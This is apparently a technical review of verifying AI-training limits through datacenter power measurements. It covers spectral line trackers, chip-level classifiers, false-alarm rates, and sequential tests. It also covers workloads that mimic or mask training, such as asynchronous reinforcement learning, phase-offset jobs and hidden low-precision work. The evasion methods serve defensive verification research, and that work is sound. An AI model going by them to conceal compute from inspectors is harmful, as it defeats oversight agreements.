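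The spectral entropy scores in *LLM-PowerTrace* are weak evidence of such a slope. Noise spread evenly across frequencies would score close to 1, and serving scored lower, but equal answer lengths and smoothed readings may also have lowered the scores. Adding up many independent replicas would weaken the noise relative to the site's load without changing the noise's slope.

A verifier could remove most of the effect of a slope by comparing each bin with its neighbours instead of with the whole band. Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the site's own records from a period known to be free of training. That would also prevent the extra false alarms, but a sloping spectrum would require a higher threshold, so the detector would miss weaker lines.

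Wilkins and colleagues' power model already simulates serving loads more realistically. It reproduces how power at one moment depends on power shortly before, and its quarter-second readings are frequent enough to cover the whole search band. Running the line tracker on its output would be an easy way to test whether the 1% false-alarm rate holds for these loads.

The strength of the noise does matter for the small background jobs. Kimpson and colleagues treat the main served model as a single unit. If it consisted of 1,000 independent replicas, its noise would be about 32 times weaker. On their figures, the standard deviation of the noise in one frequency bin would fall from about 4.6% of the site's peak power to 0.14%. Each small fine-tuning job produces a line of about 0.26% of peak power, so these jobs would probably push the score over the threshold.

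This happens because the score depends on how far a line stands out from its surroundings, not on how many megawatts it represents. The main training run's line would be about 10% of the site's peak power, nearly 40 times as strong as a fine-tuning job's. A verifier could therefore avoid many of these false alarms by also checking the line's strength in watts.

### Step times outside the search band

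The search band extends 0.2 Hz beyond each end of the range that Ko and Zhu assume for training, but many plausible runs have step frequencies outside it. A 6-second step, for example, repeats at 0.17 Hz, below the band's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. Chaudhary and colleagues expect steps of 1 to 10 seconds, and steps longer than about 3.3 seconds, which make up nearly three-quarters of that range, have their main spectral line below the limit.

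The detector might still detect some of these runs by picking up multiples of their step frequency. The 6-second step produces peaks at 0.33 and 0.5 Hz, both inside the band. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate such runs, so their detection rates don't apply here.

The 20-second steps in Meta's largest tests would be harder to detect. Their lines are 0.05 Hz apart, closer together than the detector's bins, so they would merge and none would stand out. A 16-second frame wouldn't contain one complete step.

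Kimpson and colleagues point out that the verifier can search lower frequencies by using longer frames. The present frames hold 16 one-second steps, so a frame that held 16 twenty-second steps would have to last 320 seconds. Thirty-six overlapping frames would then take about 100 minutes. That is short compared with a training run that lasts weeks, although failures might interrupt the record. Faster steps are easier to include, provided the meter is fast enough. A small model's 0.41-second steps repeat at 2.4 Hz, so the verifier would only need to raise the upper limit of the band.

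A wider search gives noise more chances to produce a high-scoring path, so the threshold would have to rise a little. The verifier could also run separate searches for fast and slow steps, with a stricter threshold for each.

### Evidence from single chips

Three studies used real hardware, but they measured single chips or small servers.

Gargiulo and Kulp classified their five-second recordings of one H200 GPU with random forests, programs in which hundreds of simple decision trees vote on the answer. One forest separated AI work from other work, and another separated AI training from inference. The 97% accuracy is for language models not in the examples used to build the forests. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 55%.

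The forests use 30 properties of each recording. Twenty-two describe the frequency content of the current, including 14 frequency bands that start at 20 Hz. The other eight describe how the strength of the current rises and falls, including how often and how strongly the pattern repeats. Training stood out mostly because of the weight update at the end of each step, which spends much of its time moving data in memory and produces a weaker, lower-frequency signal than the passes before it.

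Timing is therefore important in this test, but most of the timing patterns are too fast for a facility meter that takes ten readings a second. The test still reached 95% accuracy with only 38,000 readings a second, but that is nearly 4,000 times the meter's rate. The meter might record the dip during the weight update, because all the chips in a synchronous run update at about the same time, but it could hardly distinguish that dip from the one during gradient exchange.

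The serving half of the test was also limited. The "inference" recordings contain repeated forward passes over whole batches, similar to prefill, with no decoding and no requests arriving or leaving. The 97% result therefore shows that the current can reveal the extra work in a training step, but not how often a busy chatbot server would look like training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, logged nine readings that the chips themselves report, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to and from the processor. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. A random forest labelled 30-second windows as training or not with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

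This test seems to depend less on timing than on how hard each part of the chip is working. Of its 166 features, 117 are simple statistics, such as averages and ranges. Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows, which contain only five readings and can hardly show a repeating step. Rahman and Tajdari describe a two-stage version for practical use that separates training from inference using only shape, periodicity and the relation between successive readings. The 98.2% accuracy appears to come from a single forest with all the features, so it doesn't measure how well the timing features work alone.

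However, their separate check on one H100 gives a good reason to include timing. In 35% of the 286 non-training workloads tested, the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training. A verifier who knew only this ratio would often mistake inference for training.

The method would not work with a site meter, which records only one of the nine quantities and combines it for all the machines. Rahman and Tajdari also compared the power reported by the GPU with readings from an ordinary smart plug on a desktop computer. For 13 ordinary workloads, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported. An outside meter can therefore follow slow power changes in one machine, but the comparison does not show whether it could do so for thousands. The largest servers in the study had eight GPUs, and none of the tests involved serving many users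 at once.

Kimpson tested Scher and Thiergart's idea of recording the permitted work first and later flagging anything that looks different, which requires no examples of training. He recorded 23.4 hours on one H200 running a language model with 168 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The permitted work was decoding, prefill and idle time.

An isolation forest learned the typical patterns of this work. It splits the recordings at random by one feature after another, and an unusual recording takes fewer splits to separate from the rest than a typical one. The program used 25 features, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp, to describe each five-second window. It raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked unusual.

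The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training. When it ran continuously for one test day, it detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds. The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time. It raised no alarm in those 28 minutes, but such a short test can't rule out six false alarms an hour.

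The unusualness scores also overlapped slightly, ranging from 0.39 to 0.68 for declared work and from 0.66 to 0.71 for everything else, including training and other undeclared computing. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, so an alarm means only that the work differs from the recordings.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day, which a verifier would notice immediately. When Kimpson left idle time out of the examples but included it in the separate recordings that set the threshold, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. This mistake is harder to notice, but a verifier could discover it by asking the operator to run some known training, since the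 faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training.

The recordings also need to cover several days. When they came from about four minutes of one decoding run, the test flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decoding on other days. This would be a bigger problem at a real site, where the load changes with the hour, the day of the week and the mix of models.

Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's forests from their published data and applied them to his own recordings from the same type of chip. One version flagged as training all of the ordinary training, none of the decoding and 2.4% of the prefill. Another, built from a larger set of examples, flagged every window of prefill as training. A high score on one collection of recordings therefore doesn't reliably predict how a classifier will label serving work it wasn't trained on.

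| Test | Evidence | Result | Use of timing | At a whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues' line tracker | Simulated site power | 96–100% of training records detected, 1% false alarms | Only timing | Built for a site meter, but untested on one |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, 930 recordings | 97% accuracy | Mostly patterns faster than 20 Hz | Most features would be lost |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | Some, alongside levels of power, memory and activity | Needs trustworthy readings from each chip |
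| Kimpson's check against declared work | One H200, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Fast patterns and slower repetition | The approach could carry over with new features |

The percentages are not comparable, because the tests addressed different questions and used different data. All four studies included deliberately disguised training. The disguise made training harder to detect in some tests and usually used up some of the operator's computing capacity.

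### From five-minute windows to a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. With a 1% false-alarm rate per window, a site that only serves users would set off the line tracker about three times a day, and 94% of days would have at least one alarm. Under an agreement covering 100 such sites, inspectors would receive nearly 300 false alarms a day.

The figure of three alarms a day is uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold for their main results so that at most two of 200 serving records exceeded it. With so few records, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%, or about one to ten alarms a day, even if real serving behaved exactly like the simulation.

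The same problem is worse for tests on individual chips. If Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% applied to every 30-second window, a chip that never ran training would produce about 88 false alarms a day.

A verifier can avoid responding to most of these false alarms by counting alarms over a whole day. A training run that lasts all day should set off the tracker in nearly all of the day's 288 windows. If false alarms are independent, a serving site would have ten or more on fewer than one day in 1,000. A verifier who investigated only after ten alarms in a day would still catch a training run that the tracker detected in just one window in ten, because that run would set off about 29 alarms.

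Counting has the drawback that the verifier must fix the observation time in advance. Someone who checks the count every hour and stops as soon as it looks high gets more false alarms than the calculation allows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also use a test that the verifier can check at any time. It compares each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated serving windows and calculates

p = (1 + number of serving scores at least as high) / 5,001

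multiplier = 1 / (2√p)

The verifier multiplies the results from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

| Window's score | p | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of serving | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| As high as the top 1% of serving scores | 0.01 | 5 |
| Higher than all 5,000 serving scores | 0.0002 | 35 |

At a serving site the multiplier averages 1, so the product does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the product has at most a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without the main training run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

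If two training windows score higher than all 5,000 serving scores, the product is about 1,250 and the alarm could come after ten minutes. If the training windows only reach the top 1%, the alarm would take 25 minutes.

The test takes longer to detect training that starts after a long period of serving. The multiplier averages 1 during serving, but most windows have a multiplier below 1, so the product typically shrinks to about 10⁻²⁴ in a day. Even if every window after that had the highest multiplier, the product would take an hour and a half to rise above 1,000. The verifier could avoid this delay by starting a new product each day. The guarantee would then apply to each day separately, which allows about one false alarm per site every 1,000 days.

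The tracker scores each window separately, and both ways of combining the scores ignore the frequency of each window's best path. Two windows therefore count equally whether their best paths lie at the same frequency or at opposite ends of the band. A training run should stay at nearly the same frequency from one window to the next, apart from occasional slowdowns, while the best path through noise could appear anywhere. Requiring the best paths in successive windows to lie at similar frequencies should remove many false alarms, although nobody seems to have tested this on site power.

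Observing for longer reduces only errors that vary randomly from window to window. If the test's model of serving is wrong for a particular site, the same error recurs in every window and the apparent evidence for training keeps growing. For instance, a sloping noise spectrum that raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10% would produce about 29 false alarms a day, as many alarms as the training run produces in the counting example. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real site's false alarms could be correlated over weeks, and recommend calibrating the test on windows from that site. Calibration requires a period when the site is serving its usual users and is known not to be training, so inspectors would probably have to be present for at least part of it.

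## Workloads that do not fit the pattern

A steady rhythm in a site's power draw shows that some schedule repeats there, but not what the computation is for. Kimpson and colleagues show this with a simulated job that runs every part of a training step and then discards the updated weights. The job trains no model, but its power draw is the same as in training, so no test based on power alone could tell the two apart.

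Three classifiers separated simulated training from simulated serving without a mistake, and were then tested on seven atypical workloads. The thresholds allowed 1% false alarms.

| Simulated load | Trains a model? | Records flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the update discarded | No | 100% |
| Gradients computed, weights never updated | No | 97–100% |
| Non-AI computing loop | No | 100% |
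| Cycle of a power controller | No | 100% |
| Requests sent in regular pulses | No | 100% |
| Training that makes up half the load | Yes | 100% |
| Asynchronous training | Yes | 47–100% |

The high figures partly reflect how the researchers built the loads. They made the computing loop by taking the power curve of training and replacing its sharp corners with half-second ramps. The serving examples used to build the classifiers also had no rhythm, so any load with a rhythm looked more like training. The test shows that such mistakes can happen, but not how often they would happen at real sites.

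### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. Developers use it to teach language models to reason. In each cycle, the model generates several responses to every prompt in a batch, a program scores them, and the chips use the scores to compute gradients and update the weights. The updated model then responds to the next batch of prompts.

Generating text during reinforcement learning is the same kind of work as serving, and it usually takes up most of the training cycle. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long responses, over 90%. In the paper's own tests, which had shorter responses, generation took 49–58% of the time. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 50–80%.

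The cycles are also much longer than ordinary training steps. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports median cycles of about 8 and 15 minutes for two models. *TAILROLL* (2026) proposes a way to speed up generation; without it, the system took 52 minutes per cycle when responses could be up to 16,000 tokens long. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that the generation phase alone takes 15–20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

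| Run | Cycle | Time spent generating | Cycle frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 8 billion parameters | 462 s | 81% | 2.2 mHz |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30 billion parameters | 889 s | 87% | 1.1 mHz |
| *TAILROLL*, unimproved system | 3,135 s | 62% | 0.3 mHz |

These frequencies are less than a hundredth of the lowest frequency the line tracker searches, and a five-minute record is too short to contain one full cycle. A verifier who finds no line near 1 Hz therefore cannot conclude that the site wasn't training.

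The cycle may not contain shorter steps either. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes tests in which the training batch contained all the responses from a cycle. That implies one weight update per cycle, so the whole cycle is a single training step. A method that makes several updates from each batch would produce a short burst of ordinary steps at the end of the cycle.

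The cycle should cause deep swings in power, because the chips have to wait for the slowest response. With one 7-billion-parameter model in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99% of responses finished within 30 seconds, but the last took 88. If an operator spread 512 such responses over 32 GPUs, each running its own copy of the model, about five responses would remain after 30 seconds and at least 27 GPUs would be idle. If these were H200s like the one in *LLM-PowerTrace*, each idle GPU's power would fall from at least 500 watts to about 120. All 32 would return to high power together for the weight update.

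Swings this slow are easy to measure. Even one-minute averages, which erase the swings from ordinary training steps, would keep 97% of the amplitude at the fundamental frequency of a 462-second cycle.

But the line would not be sharp, because the length of a cycle depends on what the model writes. Sharma and colleagues predicted update times for a 12-billion-parameter model. Their predictions were typically off by about 8.5% when they used only token counts, and by 4.4% when they added the length of the longest response. The average cycle length also changes over the run as the model learns to write longer or shorter responses.

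A search would therefore need many cycles. If a verifier used the line tracker's proportions of 16 cycles per frame and 36 overlapping frames, one record of the 462-second cycle would take 38 hours. The whole run of 400 cycles lasted only about 51 hours.

### Asynchronous training

Operators can also give generation and weight updates separate pools of chips. In the synchronous version that Sharma and colleagues describe, each pool waits for the other, so the site's power still follows the cycle unless the two pools draw similar amounts of power. In the asynchronous version, the updating pool trains on responses generated with slightly older weights, and both pools can stay busy. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that recent systems increasingly use the asynchronous version.

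An outside meter would then record a mixture of the two pools' patterns. The generating pool looks like a busy serving site, except that in some systems it pauses to load new weights. The updating pool runs training steps, but perhaps not at regular intervals. In all four asynchronous tests by Sharma and colleagues, slowing the updating chips saved energy with little loss of overall speed, which suggests that these chips often waited for responses.

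DORA removes even more of the waiting. Some chips keep an older version of the weights until they have finished their long responses, while others start new responses with the latest version. Hu and colleagues used it on thousands of chips to train a model with about 500 billion parameters. A site training this way could draw fairly steady power, and a verifier might mistake it for a serving site with full servers.

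Kimpson and colleagues simulated an asynchronous training load, which two of their three classifiers detected in only 47% and 59% of records and the third detected in all of them. The simulation is a poor guide to real asynchronous training because it modelled the load as a single run with an unsteady step, in which all the chips still speed up and slow down together. In real asynchronous training, groups of chips can be at different points in their work, so their power swings partly cancel.

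### Training that synchronises rarely

Developers can also split the chips in a training run into groups that each train separately for many steps before combining their weights. This needs much less traffic between the groups, which helps when they are at different sites.

Suppose each of four sites takes 500 two-second steps between exchanges. A meter at any one site would show an ordinary line at 0.5 Hz, because the chips there still wait for one another at every step. An exchange would interrupt the steps about every 17 minutes.

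A verifier comparing the sites might mistake one large run for four smaller ones. In a fully synchronous run, a slowdown at one site affects the others at once, but with rare exchanges, each site's step frequency can drift separately. The exchanges would still happen at the same times everywhere, about 86 times a day, so matching pauses over several days would be good evidence of a single run, provided the exchange interrupts computing for long enough to be detectable.

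The same method would weaken the line if an operator used it within one site. If 16,000 chips trained in 125 groups of 128, their combined power would fluctuate about a tenth as much as in one synchronous run, because the groups would behave like independent replicas.

### Serving with a steady rhythm

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* leaves serving out of its power model because it treats serving as intermittent, small-scale and confined to separate low-power equipment. Large serving sites don't fit that description, and some kinds of serving also repeat regularly.

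A single server in a pool that only does prefill could look like a small training run. A server with eight H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model processes about 23,000 prompt tokens a second at 40% utilisation, ignoring the extra computation for long prompts. If prompts are always queued and the server fills each pass with 23,000 tokens, the passes repeat about once a second. Passes of 15,000 to 45,000 tokens would cover the whole range from 0.5 to 1.5 Hz.

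A large pool of replicas should look less like a training run, because the replicas do not start their passes together and their swings partly cancel. A verifier could still mistake the pool for a training run that uses a small part of the site.

Bulk evaluation, which runs a large set of test questions through a model, can synchronise replicas more closely because the operator may start them all at once and wait for the last answer before starting the next test. Besides any batch turnover within each replica, the site would then show the same slow decline in power as the generation phase of reinforcement learning. Synthetic-data generation, where a model writes text for training other models, would produce the same decline if the operator ran it in separate batches, but a flat load if it ran from a continuous queue.

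Network traffic could help distinguish bulk text generation from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate text need new weights after every update. For a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, that means sending 140 gigabytes to each copy. A bulk job can load its weights once and keep them. But if the generated text is later used to train a model at another site, the generating site may show no trace of that. An agreement would have to specify whether generating text for training counts as training.

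Programs that send requests at regular intervals can also produce a spectral line. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the serving load of the whole site rose and fell by 50%, 0.9 times a second. To have that effect, a real client's requests would need to reach a large share of the chips at once.

A longer record could distinguish requests sent by a clock from a training run, because the requests would be too regular. A training run with one-second steps and 1% jitter typically drifts half a step from a perfect rhythm after about 40 minutes. Requests sent by an accurate clock would stay in rhythm for days if the servers' response delay did not vary.

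### Permitted jobs and hardware

An agreement may allow fine-tuning. In the traces in *LLM-PowerTrace*, the forward and backward passes of each micro-batch form a smaller rhythm within each step. Larger training runs can have the same rhythm, so it does not distinguish them from fine-tuning.

Scientific simulations can also keep many chips in step. A weather model may give each chip one part of the atmosphere. The chips simulate a short interval of time, then exchange values at the borders of their regions before starting the next. If each interval takes about a second to compute and the simulation uses the whole site, the swings add up just as they do in training.

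Hardware can produce spectral lines of its own. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a component at 0.31–0.45 Hz, the same frequency range as training steps of 2.2 to 3.2 seconds. They attribute it to the chip's power management. It appeared whenever the load varied over time, but not when the chip was idle or under constant load. They took the readings from the chip's own sensor, so the result still needs checking with an external meter.

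Lines from independent controllers should matter less as a site grows. For example, each controller might cause a 30-watt swing, a value Kimpson and colleagues use in one simulation, while training might cause a 210-watt swing on each chip.

| Chips | Combined controller swing | Training swing | Training is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 W | 210 W | 7 times |
| 100 | 300 W | 21 kW | 70 times |
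| 16,000 | 3.8 kW | 3.4 MW | 885 times |

The controllers act at different moments, so their combined effect grows only as the square root of the number of chips. This reasoning fails if something synchronises them, such as a shared power limit. It also doesn't apply to a single controller that governs the cooling or power of a whole hall.

### Why a line does not give the size of a run

A large training run and a small one can produce lines of equal strength. The line depends on how far each chip's power drops and for how long, as well as on the number of chips. For chips that draw 700 watts at their peak, a line with an amplitude of 1 MW could come from any of these runs:

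| Drop in each chip's power | Share of the step | Contribution per chip | Chips needed for 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 108 W | 9,200 |
| 30% | 5% | 21 W | 48,000 |
| 80%, as in the fine-tuning model | 20% | 210 W | 4,800 |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten, even without jitter or smoothing. If an active filter let through only 1.6% of the swing, the true number would be about 60 times larger again.

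A verifier could estimate how long the low phase of each step lasts by comparing the strength of the line at twice the step frequency with that of the main line. The ratio is 0.59 if the low phase takes up 30% of the step, and 0.99 if it takes up 5%. It does not show how deep the drop is on each chip.

At a site with several jobs, the combined power swing also depends on when each job started. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes using this dependence to protect the grid. A delay of a few seconds barely matters to a job that lasts for hours, but it can make one job's high-power phase coincide with another's low-power phase, so several large runs could together produce only a small swing.

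The operator would need to correct such an arrangement regularly. Two jobs with one-second steps and 1% jitter typically drift half a step apart after about 1,250 steps, or 20 minutes. If the operator set the offset only at the start, a longer record would show the combined swing growing and shrinking.

### What total power can limit

Total energy is also a poor measure of a run's size, because the energy used per operation varies. In their study of covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues divide a chip's energy use into declared work, hidden work and overhead, but a verifier with an outside meter can measure only the sum.

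On the A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. An 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. Overhead power could fall anywhere within a 41-watt range. A high reading could therefore come from declared work that used a lot of energy per operation, or from declared work that used less plus something hidden.

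If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, the energy total allows hidden work of up to

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

times that capacity, where 0.26 comes from the uncertain overhead. The hidden work also has to fit into the time left on the chip, which limits it to

2 × (1 − h)

The factor of 2 is there because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. More declared work leaves more room in the energy total for hidden work but less time to do it. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where hidden work could reach 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity.

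This may overstate the problem, since it assumes that declared work, hidden work and overhead can all use as little energy as possible at once. In a hardware test, Kimpson and colleagues ran hidden work equal to 41% of capacity without raising total energy use above that of an honest run. The true maximum on this chip should therefore lie between 0.41 and 1.16.

Extra information lowers the upper limit:

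| What the verifier knows or assumes | Limit on hidden work, as a multiple of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| The same, and any hidden work is also 16-bit | 0.66 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| The same, and any hidden work is also 16-bit | 0.23 |
| Energy cost from re-running, and hidden work like two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
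| The same, with the overhead of a chip in use | 0.059 |

The 16-bit rows are the most relevant to hidden training, because the researchers think a frontier model would very probably need that precision. The limits of 0.071 and 0.059 come from 8-bit forward passes through a layer of a finished model, which is closer to serving than to training.

Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1, and the researchers know of no method that a verifier could use today to check it.

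All these figures describe one type of chip, measured with its own energy counter. Kimpson and colleagues give no figures for a whole site, where an outside meter would add uncertainty about cooling and power conversion. Even if 0.059 held for a site of 16,000 chips, the unexplained work could equal the full capacity of about 940 of them. At 0.66, it could equal that of about 10,600.

### Which cases more information could settle

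Longer records help when the unusual feature is slow. They can show the cycles of reinforcement learning, the pauses when separate groups combine their weights, and the unnatural regularity of requests sent on a timer. They can also show whether a rhythm changes with user demand, as it probably would in a prefill pool. They would not distinguish training from a permitted job that runs for as long with the same step.

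Lines from hardware need a different remedy. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a catalogue of known lines for each facility, like those gravitational-wave researchers keep for their detectors. Inspectors would need access to the hardware to compile it. If the verifier then ignored every line in a listed band, an operator could hide training by choosing a step frequency in that band. Recording the expected strength of each line would reduce this risk, because the verifier could flag any line that was too strong. For example, 16,000 independent controllers could hardly produce a swing of several megawatts.

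For fine-tuning, simulations and bulk evaluation, the most useful addition is probably a declaration from the operator of when each job runs, how many chips it uses and its step time. The verifier could then ask the operator at short notice to pause a job or change its batch size. If the line stayed the same, the declared job would not be its source.

A declaration could help with reinforcement learning too. A verifier could use the number of tokens in each cycle and the length of the longest response to predict how long the cycle should take, then compare the prediction with the meter readings. If the prediction errors were about 4%, as in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, a false log would have to match the real cycles fairly closely over hundreds of updates to escape detection.

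Even a perfect match between a declaration and the meter readings confirms only the schedule. Inspectors would have to re-run a sample of the work, or compare the weights before and after it, to find out whether a job trains a model or discards its updates.
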